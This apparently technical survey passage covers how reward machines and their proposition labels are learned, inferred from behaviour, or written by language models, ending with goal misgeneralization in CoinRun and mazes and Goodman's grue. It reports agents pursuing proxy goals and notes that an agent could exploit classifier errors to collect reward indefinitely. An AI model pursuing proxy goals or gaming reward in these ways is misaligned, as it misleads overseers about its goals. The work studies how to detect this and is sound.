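The count of 24 assumes that the network treats all squares with the same true label alike, but the rewards don't require this. In a 5 by 5 grid with one square for each item, the gem square and the 21 empty squares are all irrelevant to the task. A network could label each of these 22 squares "gem" or "empty cell" independently, so 6 × 2²², or about 25 million, labeling functions predict every reward. Most of these are unlikely because networks that read images tend to treat similar images alike, due to their design rather than the task.

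The altered labels don't harm the agent's performance on the original task. If the machine is in state u after reading them, its rewards from then on will be correct whatever the agent does next, because the shortcut works for every possible sequence. So u contains everything about the past that the policy needs. The labels cause errors when someone uses them for another purpose. If the network has swapped "pickaxe" and "door", an agent with the new task "pickaxe, then door" will go to the door first. A person who reads the machine state as "has visited the pickaxe" will also be wrong, and no reward from the original task could reveal the mistake.

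### Many tasks with one labeling function

A second task can rule out a shortcut that the original task allows. For example, 24 assignments fit the task of visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door. If the same labels must also predict the rewards for "pickaxe, then door", only 4 remain, because the order identifies the pickaxe and the door, and the lava is then the only target left. Adding the task "visit the gem" leaves only the intended assignment. More generally, two propositions can be swapped unless at least one task treats them differently.

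Pannacci and colleagues apply this idea to LTL tasks. They train a single labeling network on 10,000 formulas, each with its own machine, using only the sparse rewards of LTL2Action (1 for success, −1 for failure). Most episodes with no reward contain little information, so the program keeps them only if the predicted labels wrongly implied success or failure.

In the gridworld, the labeling network converged within a million frames, 5% of a full training run. It learned faster on tasks with an item to avoid, because the agent's failures also produced a signal. On those tasks the agents averaged a return of 0.990, against 0.992 with the true labels. An earlier method that also works without labels (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) averaged 0.031. On unseen formulas with longer sequences, the agents with learned labels did about as well as those with true labels (0.767 against 0.745). In a second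 environment with continuous movement, every agent failed the avoidance tasks, even with the true labels. The labeling network was still more than 95% accurate there, so an agent's failure at a task doesn't mean the labels are bad.

The results are good evidence that task variety removes shortcuts in practice. A network that had swapped the labels for the egg and the door would have sent agents to the wrong item whenever an unseen formula specified an order. But variety can remove only confusions that affect at least one formula, and the evidence is experimental, so it does not guarantee that training will find the intended labels even when they are the only ones that fit.

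Variety in the environment also matters. Pannacci and colleagues place the items at random in every episode, because with a fixed layout the network would only need to memorize one image per proposition. "At the pickaxe" and "at square (2, 3)" could also be true in exactly the same states, and then no number of formulas would distinguish them. Random placement distinguishes these two, but not "at the pickaxe" and "at the brown object" if the pickaxe is always the only brown object.

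This method also needs the true labeling function to produce its rewards. The agent has no access to the function, but the environment applies it to each episode and checks the result against the formula. In a real office, a person would have to provide the rewards by judging whether the robot had succeeded at many different tasks, and those judgments would supply the meaning of the propositions.

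### Learning the machine and the labels together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also drops the assumption that the machine is known. It keeps the same equations but also learns the entries of the transition and reward matrices. A softmax function turns each row into probabilities, and a temperature setting pushes them toward 0 and 1 so the result resembles an ordinary machine. All the parameters are trained on the same reward errors.

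The user only has to choose the number of propositions and the number of machine states. In experiments on the same eight tasks, Dewidar and Umili set the number of propositions to the true value of five, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The method generally earned more reward than a recurrent network, especially on tasks with something to avoid. Using 5 or 30 machine states made little difference.

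That last result casts doubt on how readable the learned machines are. The three-target task needs eight states, because the agent may have visited any of eight sets of targets, each with different consequences. A machine that is always in exactly one of five states can't represent this. But the learned model passes the policy a vector of five probabilities, which can encode more than five situations. This may help the agent but make the machine harder to interpret. Dewidar and Umili present the finite automaton as an advantage for explanation, but their experiments measure reward and don't compare the learned machine or labels with the true ones.

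Learning both the machine and the labeling function also leaves the propositions without names. When the machine was known, its transitions contained the name "pickaxe", and the network had to attach that name to the right square. Here the network outputs "proposition 1" to "proposition 5". All 5! = 120 ways of numbering them give the same predictions, so a person has to look at the states that activate each proposition and name it afterward. The choice of five propositions matters more, because it limits how finely they can divide the environment. Four would be enough for the three-target task (one for each target and one for everything else), so the fifth can divide the irrelevant squares in any way.

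Dewidar and Umili cite one earlier method that learns both parts, from *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024). They describe it as inductive logic programming, but it uses integer linear programming, which has the same abbreviation, ILP. Standard solvers can handle integer linear programs, which are sets of linear constraints on whole-number variables.

Hyde and Santos begin with reward conflicts, in which the same transition (s, a, s′) earns different rewards at different times. The program assigns a machine state before and after each step of each episode. Every episode must start in the same machine state, and each later step must start in the machine state where the previous step ended. A given transition from a given machine state must always lead to the same next machine state and reward. Like JIRP, the method looks for the smallest machine that fits, and ties go to the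 machine with the fewest edges between different states. A transition that moves the machine to a different state is a "hidden trigger".

The four office episodes used earlier to infer a machine by hand contain one such conflict. Stepping down from (4, 5) into the office earns a reward of 1 in episodes 1 and 3 and 0 in episodes 2 and 4. A machine with two states and one trigger resolves the conflict, but the trigger can be either the step left into the coffee machine or the step right out of it, and both solutions have the same number of states and edges. Neither trigger would fire if the agent entered the coffee machine from below and left the same way, because those are different transitions.

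This amounts to a vocabulary with one proposition per transition. Like the vocabulary with one proposition per square, it can separate regular coffee from decaf but is useless in another building. The method also needs the same transitions to recur, so it doesn't apply directly to camera images. Dewidar and Umili's network can handle images and, in principle, generalize to new ones.

### Learning each proposition from examples

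If rewards leave the propositions ambiguous, the agent can learn them more directly from examples of each one. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains an ordinary classifier on recorded trajectories, with every step labeled, to predict which propositions are true in a state. A user can then write any reward machine over the same vocabulary, and the agent trains without rewards from the environment, computing its own from the predicted labels.

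The experiments used two environments. One is a gridworld with triangles and circles in three colors, with 5,000 recorded trajectories of random movement. Its propositions are "red", "green", "blue", "triangle" and "circle", and several can be true at once, so "red triangle" needs no separate proposition. The other is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. A person operated the arm for 350 trajectories, none of which involved more than one box.

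The agent nevertheless learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order, with a perfect score. In the gridworld it averaged at least 0.94 out of 1 on three tasks and matched the best known result on a fourth, endless task. It did less well (0.61) when it had to find a green box that might be in a closed drawer. Networks that learned whole tasks from the same data failed almost completely. One of them, which predicted each task's rewards directly, produced robot policies that scored well on its predicted rewards but badly on the true ones.

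The comparison shows the value of learning propositions separately, because the recordings contained many examples of lifting one box but no successful example of picking up three. Labels alone were not enough for the robot, since random movement almost never lifts a box. The system also learned from the recordings how close each state is to making each proposition true or false, and rewarded the agent for getting closer. Without these extra rewards, the agent scored zero on every robot task.

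The labels on the examples give the propositions their meaning. In these experiments a handcrafted labeling function provided the labels, although Li and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could do so instead. Labeled examples rule out the permutations that were a problem for Neural Reward Machines, because a classifier that swapped "red" and "green" would be wrong on its training data. However, a classifier can't learn to distinguish propositions that are true in exactly the same examples, such as "coffee" and "in a corner" if every recorded coffee machine were in a corner.

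Such a mistake would also be harder to correct in Ground-Compose-Reinforce than in Neural Reward Machines, where a false label can lead to a wrong reward prediction and training then reduces the error. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the labels determine the rewards, so an agent that finds a state where the classifier is wrong can collect reward there indefinitely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the propositions can remain ambiguous even though a reward machine specifies unambiguously how they combine.

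### Language models as authors of the labels

Language models have learned a good deal about how people use words such as "key" and "door". *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge to produce the whole specification. Given a description of the task and an image of the environment, GPT-4o writes the reward machine and a Python function for each event, such as picking up a key. A second model, or a person in its place, criticizes the result over several rounds.

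The generated machines and labels let agents solve several long gridworld tasks and a Minecraft-like task that required gathering wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond. Agents without the machine made little or no progress on these tasks. In a separate test, open-weight models of different sizes wrote specifications for 1,000 tasks, and another language model judged them. Larger models were more often correct. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labeling code.

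Creus Castanyer and colleagues also report where people had to intervene. In a task about unlocking a door, the first version had no event for dropping the key after picking it up. Even if the code had detected every pickup correctly, the machine would still have recorded a key that the agent no longer held. After a person pointed this out, the model added an event for losing the key, which returns the machine to its initial state and takes back the 0.1 reward for the pickup. A human designer might also have missed this event, since noticing it requires thinking about what the agent might do. In another task, the first version rewarded too few intermediate steps, and a person suggested counting new rooms and doors as progress.

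The Python functions depend on information from the simulator. *RM-VLM* (2026) notes that ARM-FM writes them using the environment's source code, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. The simulator's programmer has already decided what counts as holding a key, so the language model only has to find the right variable.

RM-VLM replaces the code with a vision-language model, which uses images to answer a question about each proposition, such as whether the drawer is open. A language model generates the propositions and the machine. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, does both jobs. In 120 test runs, it always included every proposition the tasks needed, and 114 of the resulting machines were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed. However, the experiments that trained agents used the expert's propositions and machines, so they tested the model's labels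 but not its choice of propositions.

Label accuracy varied widely. In a gridworld of colored shapes, it was 99.6%. In a simulated robot scene, the model was right about whether a cube was in the drawer 99.3% of the time, but right about whether the window was fully open only 59% of the time. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so a detector that always output "no" would have been right 64% of the time.

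The question said that a partly open window did not count as open. The model detected only 40% of the fully open windows, apparently because it couldn't identify the window's position reliably. A looser meaning of "open" would not explain the misses, since a model that reported any open window would have detected nearly all the fully open ones. For "drawer is open", by contrast, the model detected 90% of the open drawers, but only 56% of its detections were correct, so it labeled many closed drawers as open.

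A smaller network then learned to imitate these labels, because querying the large model at every step would be too slow. In the gridworld, this network was almost 100% accurate, better than the labels it learned from, because the few errors in those labels followed no pattern it could learn. For the window, it was 58% accurate, no better than the labels.

Agents could still solve some tasks with these labels. RM-VLM tracks a belief over machine states, using each label's error rates and facts such as that a locked drawer can't open. Agents that had to open both the drawer and the window succeeded 98% of the time, the same as with perfect labels, compared with 59% when the program treated each label as correct. But when they had to close and lock both, they succeeded only 53% of the time, compared with 97% with perfect labels. Even with a pretrained model, the method still needed true labels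 for a set of recorded trajectories to estimate the error rates.

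## Recovering labels and machine together from an agent's behavior

Most of the methods so far learn from rewards. Someone who wants to know what a trained agent is pursuing often can't see its rewards, because they are used only in training, and a deployed agent produces only states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from such behavior. Shehab and colleagues extended it to reward machines, first with a 2025 method that takes the labels as given and infers the machine, then with an April 2026 follow-up that infers the labels as well.

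### Different actions, different machine states

The 2025 method relies on the earlier equation π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the machine state that the trace σ leads to. If two traces lead to the same machine state, the agent must act the same way after both when it is in the same environment state. So if it acts differently there, the traces must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of traces a negative example.

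In the patrol task, the agent repeatedly visits rooms A, B, C and D in order and earns a reward of 1 for each completed round. The true machine has four states, one for each room the agent may need next. In room B, the agent needs C after the trace A, B, but needs D after A, B, C, B because it has already visited C. It moves differently from the same square after each trace, so the two traces form a negative example. Identical moves wouldn't show that the traces lead to the same machine state, since two states can call for the same move from a particular square.

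As in JIRP, a SAT solver then searches for the smallest machine that fits the data. Here, a machine fits if it distinguishes every such pair. The SAT encoding has one variable for each statement "proposition k moves machine state i to machine state j", so four propositions and four machine states require 64 variables.

The solver finds the transitions but not the rewards. A last step looks for rewards that would make the observed policy optimal, which requires a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Shehab and colleagues assume an entropy-regularized agent, which maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, u, a)/λ), where Q is the long-run value of the action, including future bonuses for randomness. With λ = 1, as in their experiments,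 an action worth 1 more than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

On the patrol task, traces of up to six labels were enough to recover the true machine up to the names of its states. The solver found six solutions, one for each way of naming the three states other than the fixed initial state. The optional rule that repeated labels change nothing reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. In a version with a hallway between the rooms, the shortest trace to the last machine state was A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C, and the method needed traces of up to nine labels.

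### Machines that produce the same behavior

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if they lead to the same actions after every trace, so no amount of observed behavior can distinguish them. Machines that output the same rewards for every trace are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can output different rewards. Observing behavior therefore narrows down the machine less than observing rewards does.

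A block-stacking task shows how much of a reward machine can be lost when it is recovered from behavior. A robot should build one configuration of three blocks and then a second, while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step. If it builds the forbidden configuration on the way, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so an entropy-regularized agent moves blocks at random. The true machine has four states, including separate ones for permanent success and permanent failure, but the method returned a machine with three. The smaller machine can still reward success more by giving a single large reward, since 1 per step forever is worth 100 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions.

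If the labels were also unknown, the structural constraints might allow the desired and forbidden configurations to share a label. The error would become apparent only when someone tried to fit rewards to the machine, because no reward for the shared label could explain why the robot seeks one configuration and avoids the other.

### Behavior from limited data

An observer usually has to estimate action probabilities from counts, and small samples differ by chance. Shehab and colleagues accept a negative example only if the difference is statistically reliable. If the agent has |A| actions and has been in a state n times after a given trace, the estimated probabilities are off by more than ε in total with a probability of at most

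(2^|A| − 2) · e^(−nε²/2).

They set ε to half the observed difference and require the error probabilities for the two traces to sum to at most a threshold α.

Suppose an agent with four actions goes left 80% of the time and right 20% after one trace, and the reverse after another. The differences in action probabilities add up to 1.2, so ε = 0.6, and with α = 0.001 the observer needs about 57 visits after each trace. If the split is instead 55 to 45, ε is only 0.1, and the observer needs about 2,050.

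Some false differences still get through, and they can leave the solver with no solution. The method therefore has a tolerant version that satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of all of them. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that touches three colored targets in order. From a million trajectories, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false. The strict version found no machine, while the tolerant version found two, up to renaming. It found the same two after the researchers used the true machine to remove the false examples.

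They also used 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 positions. The labels were "water", "home" and, for every other position, "intermediate". When limited to two machine states, the solver returned a single machine, which fits earlier findings that thirsty mice first seek water and then explore or go home. But each trajectory has only 22 steps, so the data average about 35 steps per position, and fewer once those steps are divided by trace.

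The inferred rewards explain little of the mice's behavior. The policy implied by the fitted rewards was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's policy, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, and Shehab and colleagues had to raise the minimum to 0.05 to fit rewards.

The researchers also chose the three labels. If a mouse changes its behavior after reaching a particular dead end, a machine over these labels can't single out that event.

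### One label for two rooms

The patrol grid is small enough that we can work out the effects of a wrong vocabulary by hand. Suppose room A is the top left quarter of the 4 by 4 grid, B the top right, C the bottom right and D the bottom left, with square (1, 1) in the bottom left corner. An observer gives B and C the same label, "east". The two histories below start in room A and end on the same square in room B.

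| Squares visited | Rooms | Trace with the merged label | Room the agent needs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3) | A, B, C, B | A, east, east, east | D |
| (2, 3), (3, 3), (4, 3), (3, 3) | A, B, B, B | A, east, east, east | C |

From (3, 3), moving left puts the agent on a shortest route to D but takes it away from C, so the agent goes left more often after the first history than after the second. No machine over this vocabulary can account for the difference, just as none could distinguish regular coffee from decaf when both were labeled "coffee".

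An observer who keeps the full histories can see this contradiction. But the 2025 method groups actions by trace, so it would average the two behaviors and could not treat two equal traces as a negative example.

The mistake still shows indirectly in the average behavior. After the trace A, east, the agent at (3, 3) has just entered B and always needs C. After A, east, east, east, it sometimes needs D, so its average behavior differs and the two traces form a negative example. As in the decaf example, a machine can separate them by counting labels, unless the observer adds the rule that repeated labels change nothing. With that rule, the solver finds no machine of any size.

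Some agents' behavior would never reveal that a label merges two rooms. If the agent's task is to visit A, then either B or C, then D, nothing in its behavior depends on whether it visited B or C. The single label "East" for both rooms is then enough to describe that part of its behavior.

The mistake can also go unnoticed if the agent patrols perfectly. Suppose it never slips and always takes the shortest round, through the four central squares. Then it never returns from C to B, and it always takes the same action on each square. A machine with one state explains this behavior under either vocabulary, so the observer has no evidence that the agent remembers anything. In the experiments, the agent takes detours because its entropy-regularized policy is stochastic and because the grid sometimes moves it to a neighboring square.

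### Learning the labels from the same evidence

The two histories in the table can also help an observer who has no labels. They differ only in their third square, which is (3, 2) in one and (4, 3) in the other. If those squares had the same label, the traces would be identical and the machine would end in the same state. Since the agent acts differently after the two histories, the squares must have different labels.

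The April 2026 method applies this reasoning to the whole grid. Its input is the history policy π(a | s, τ), the agent's action probabilities given the current state s and the state history τ. A negative example is now a pair of state histories that end in the same state but are followed by different actions. The solver chooses a proposition for every state along with the machine's transitions, so that the two histories in each pair lead to different machine states. Hyde and Santos's method also works without given propositions, but it needs rewards, which the April 2026 method does not.

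On the patrol task, histories of up to nine states produced 414 million negative examples. The researchers grouped them by final square and sampled 5,000 from each group. The solver returned 36 solutions, all equal to the true machine and the true rooms up to renaming. There are 36 because the initial machine state and the label of the first square are fixed, leaving 3! = 6 ways to name the other machine states and 3! = 6 ways to name the other propositions. Swapped propositions were reasoning shortcuts when the machine was given with named propositions, but they aren't here because the propositions have no names in advance.

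With four propositions and four machine states, there are 4¹⁵ ways to label the remaining squares and 4¹⁶ ways to connect the machine, which gives a search space of about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The method also recovered rooms shaped like Tetris pieces. In a warehouse task, it found the pickup square, the drop-off square and a danger zone of four squares. There were 12 solutions, which differed only by renaming.

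The count of 36 depends on a limit of four propositions. A spare proposition could divide squares unnecessarily, as in Dewidar and Umili's experiments. For example, it could split room B in two.

### How much history is enough

Nine steps are far fewer than the theory requires. Both methods come with a proof that histories of length

l\* = |S| · u_max²

are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the maximum number of machine states. For the 4 by 4 grid with four machine states, this is 16 × 4² = 256.

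The proof runs the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. Each step has an environment state, a state of the true machine and a state of the candidate, so there are at most |S| · u_max² combinations. A history longer than that must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history with the same final combination. So if a pair of long histories rules out the candidate, some pair of histories no longer than l\* also rules it out.

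Every square has at least two neighbors, so there are at least 2²⁵⁵ (about 6 × 10⁷⁶) histories of length 256, too many to list. But the observer can stop as soon as all remaining solutions are equal up to renaming, because longer histories can only eliminate solutions and never eliminate the true one.

Not knowing the labels still makes the problem much harder. With known labels, the patrol task needed traces of up to six labels and at most seven seconds of solving. Without them, it needed histories of up to nine states and about two hours of solving.

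### Choosing which histories to compare

Most pairs of histories give the solver no new information, so the follow-up includes an active version that chooses which pairs to query. For the patrol task, it begins with all histories of up to six states, which leave 1,152 solutions. It samples these solutions and searches for pairs of longer histories on which they disagree, preferably pairs where half the sample predicts the same machine state after both histories and half predicts different ones. It then requests the agent's action probabilities after both histories. If the probabilities differ, it eliminates every solution that predicted the same machine state; if they are equal, it eliminates none.

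| Patrol task | All histories | Active queries |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The active version uses far less memory but only halves the running time, because the initial search over histories of up to six states takes 2,350 of its 3,545 seconds. With a sample of 200 solutions and 250 queries at each new length, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the correct 36 solutions by length 13. Randomly chosen queries left an average of 378 solutions. In the warehouse task, all 15 trials with a sample of 100 solutions succeeded by length 12, while random queries produced no useful constraints even at length 20.

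To make these queries, the observer must be able to put the agent through any chosen history and then obtain its action probabilities. This is realistic for a simulated policy but not for a mouse.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The follow-up assumes a known model of the environment and exact access to the history policy of an optimal, entropy-regularized agent. However, Shehab and colleagues point out that their 2025 method uses neither the transition probabilities nor the policy's optimality until it computes the rewards. To find the machine's structure, it needs only an agent whose behavior depends on the past through a finite machine that reads labels. The negative examples in the 2026 method follow from the same equation, so a suboptimal agent still reveals its machine states if it acts differently in them.

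The inferred rewards are more sensitive to a wrong model of the agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related model, the Boltzmann-rational agent, whose probability of choosing an action also rises exponentially with the action's value, but which doesn't account for its own randomness when planning. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, an observer who assumes this model can be wrong only about the agent's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal agent tolerates essentially no error.

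Exact knowledge of the policy is the most demanding assumption. A round of the 2025 patrol task takes at least four steps, so patrolling earns at most 0.25 per step, while choosing evenly among four actions earns an entropy bonus of log 4 ≈ 1.39 per step. An optimal agent must do at least as well as a random one, so its entropy must average at least about 1.14, roughly that of an even choice among three actions. The agent therefore wanders the grid with a mild preference for the next room. Exact probabilities reveal this preference immediately, but an observer who only has action counts may need thousands of visits after each history to detect it. The follow-up leaves this estimation problem to future work.

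The method also treats all of the agent's memory as part of its task. But the follow-up notes that an agent may also need memory because it can't see everything. In the cookie domain, the agent has to remember which rooms it has checked, although its reward depends only on eating a cookie. An observer who applied the method there would get machine states that record the search, and nothing would distinguish them from the goal.

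Finally, the method gives each state exactly one proposition. This works for four separate rooms, but in other tasks several propositions may be true at once. Four groups of squares could represent four separate properties, or the four combinations of two properties that can overlap, such as "warm" and "near a window". The grouping alone isn't enough to tell which description is right.

### A grouping of squares and a property of squares

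The recovered labeling function is a list of 16 squares, each with one of four arbitrary symbols. It shows which squares belong together for this agent without anyone having to specify the rooms beforehand, which is an advantage over a vocabulary chosen by the observer. But it doesn't show why they belong together. "In the top right quarter" and "has a blue floor" might describe the same four squares, and both would fit the agent's behavior.

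Suppose someone adds a seventeenth square next to room B. The list has no entry for it, and all four symbols are compatible with everything the agent has done. Descriptions that fit the old squares may label the new one differently, and the goals they suggest may also differ. Because the solver isn't biased toward compact or regular groups, it could recover the Tetris-shaped rooms, but it also can't predict the new square's label.

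A method can make such predictions if it restricts the form of the propositions. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) represent propositions as regions with adjustable boundaries, such as boxes, and learn these regions together with an LTL formula from successful demonstrations alone. They assume that the demonstrator approximately minimizes a known objective, such as path length, while satisfying the formula. A detour through a region is then evidence that the task requires visiting that region. To test a candidate formula, the method searches for a trajectory that satisfies it and does clearly better on the objective than the demonstration. If one exists, the candidate must be wrong, since the demonstrator would have had no reason to choose the worse trajectory.

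In one of their tasks, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. After one demonstration, the method confused one of the regions with the building. With two or more, it found the correct formula. Here too, the matching of symbols to regions is arbitrary unless someone supplies labels. In another test, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. One floor plan didn't reveal that the coffee machine had to come before the goal, because the shortest route was the same length with or without that requirement. A second floor plan, in which the robot had to double back, revealed the order.

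A box determines whether each point is inside or outside, including points that no demonstration visited. Chou and colleagues also compute which points lie inside every region consistent with the data and which lie outside all of them. The labels of the remaining points are still uncertain. These predictions are only as accurate as the assumption about shape. In the test with two floor plans, the researchers supplied the regions for each plan, and only the formula carried over from one to the other.

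Without such an assumption, an observer has to let the agent visit the seventeenth square and compare what the agent does afterward with what it does after visiting A, B, C or D. The observer can then assign the square to a group, but has to repeat the test for each new square.

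## When the observer's propositions are not the agent's

The seventeenth square is a small example of a general problem. An observer has to describe an agent's goal in some vocabulary, but an agent that learned from images or text may act on distinctions that the vocabulary lacks. If these distinctions have matched the observer's propositions in every state so far, the observer can't detect the difference from the data.

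### The argument in steps

1. An inference method chooses among reward machines over the observer's vocabulary. The goal it reports can mention only propositions from that vocabulary.
2. A trained agent acts on distinctions that its own network learned from its observations.
3. One of the observer's propositions and one of the agent's distinctions can have the same truth value in every observed state. On the data, they are coextensive.
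4. Swapping one for the other changes no trace in the data, so it changes no predicted reward or action. The machine also keeps the same states and transitions.
5. The two can still differ in a state that nobody has observed yet.
6. Therefore, an inferred machine can fit every observation, have the right structure, and name the wrong goal.
7. The method's confidence won't reveal the mistake, because the method compares the machine only with others over the same vocabulary.

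Suppose the coffee machine stood at (3, 6) throughout training. An agent with its own memory, such as a recurrent network, may have learned to go to that square and then to the office. The inferred reward machine has two states, with coffee before the office, and predicts every reward. If someone then moves the coffee machine, an agent that learned this route still walks to the now-empty square and then to the office. The inferred reward machine has the correct number and order of stages but misdescribes what the agent does in the first one.

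The claim about the vocabulary is true by construction for every method that takes labels as given. Methods that also learn the labels return unnamed groups of states, so no one can name the wrong goal until someone interprets the groups. Whether agents learn their own distinctions and how often these differ from the observer's are empirical questions, and the argument shows only that the mistake is possible.

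### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right, behind obstacles that kill on contact.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, using only the pixels on the screen. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

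Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The success rate alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the agent wanted the coin but often failed to get it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so a weak attraction to the coin remains possible.

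The failure depends on how reliably the coin appears at the end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much better in the tests, and raising that share helped further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

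The share of training levels that must separate the goal from its proxy varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of the levels was enough to keep agents from heading for the dish instead.

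They also prove that training may not correct an agent that pursues a substitute goal if few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward, it can end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

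Rare exceptions are still useful to an observer. If 2% of 100,000 levels have a moved coin, the observer can check whether the agent goes for the coin in those 2,000 levels.

### The same levels in two vocabularies

Let "coin" be true when the agent touches the coin, and "end" be true when the agent reaches the right end of the level. In the original training levels, both first become true on the last step of every successful episode.

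Suppose the vocabulary contains only "coin". The smallest consistent reward machine has one machine state besides "done" and gives a reward of 10 for the label {coin}. This machine describes the reward exactly. An observer who infers the goal from behavior will get the same answer, because the agent might seek the coin, avoid it or be indifferent to it, and only seeking it explains why the agent crosses one level after another.

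More data make the observer more certain that the agent seeks the coin, even though the agent is heading for the end of the level. Suppose a completed level is 20 times as likely from an agent that seeks the coin as from one that is indifferent. After ten completed levels, the evidence favors coin-seeking over indifference by about ten trillion (20¹⁰) to one.

Adding "end" to the vocabulary changes the result. By Bayes' rule,

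P(coin | data) / P(end | data) = [P(data | coin) / P(data | end)] · [P(coin) / P(end)].

Here "coin" and "end" stand for the two possible goals. Both give the same reward for every training episode, so any model that derives the agent's actions from its rewards predicts the same behavior for both. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the observer's initial preference between the goals doesn't change, however many episodes they collect.

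The tie also appears in the machines. A successful episode now ends with the label {coin, end}, and the labels {coin} and {end} never occur. A machine could give a reward of 0 or 10 for each of these unseen labels, so four single-state machines fit.

| Goal | Reward for {coin} alone | Reward for {end} alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the end | 0 | 10 |
| Reach both at once | 0 | 0 |
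| Reach either one | 10 | 10 |

A method that favors short rules will discard the last two, but it has no basis for choosing between "coin" and "end". If its solver stops at the first solution, nobody will see the tie, so the method has to list all the smallest solutions, as Shehab and colleagues do.

### Grue

A better way of weighing past evidence would not break this tie. Nelson Goodman showed why in 1955 with the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines an object as grue if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds first examined after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

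The propositions "end" and "coin" are related in much the same way. They have the same truth value in every level where the coin is at the end, but can differ in any other level.

The objection that "grue" has a more complicated definition, one that mentions a time, depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means "blue if examined before t and green otherwise". Then "green" has the more complicated definition, "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise". *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this as a difficulty for Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The search for the smallest reward machine has the same weakness, since a machine's size depends on the vocabulary.

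Goodman's solution was to prefer the word that people have used in more past predictions, which he called "better entrenched". If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has a better entrenched word, the evidence supports neither over the other. "Coin" and "end" are both ordinary words, so this rule probably wouldn't break the tie. Philosophers still disagree about the riddle. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) offers another answer and stresses that the problem is to explain why only some equally supported statements count as legitimate conjectures.

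Human usage is a poor guide to an agent's goal, because the observer wants to know which distinction a particular network will extend to new cases, and networks may not share human habits. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies Goodman's riddle to deep networks, which can detect features that people find incomprehensible.

### Which distinctions agents extend to new cases

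Data from one agent's training can't show which distinction the agent learned, but evidence from similar agents can make some answers more likely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. Finally, they offered every agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with new colors or shapes, and recorded which object it reached first.

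The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate them, although training had not required consistent preferences between new objects.

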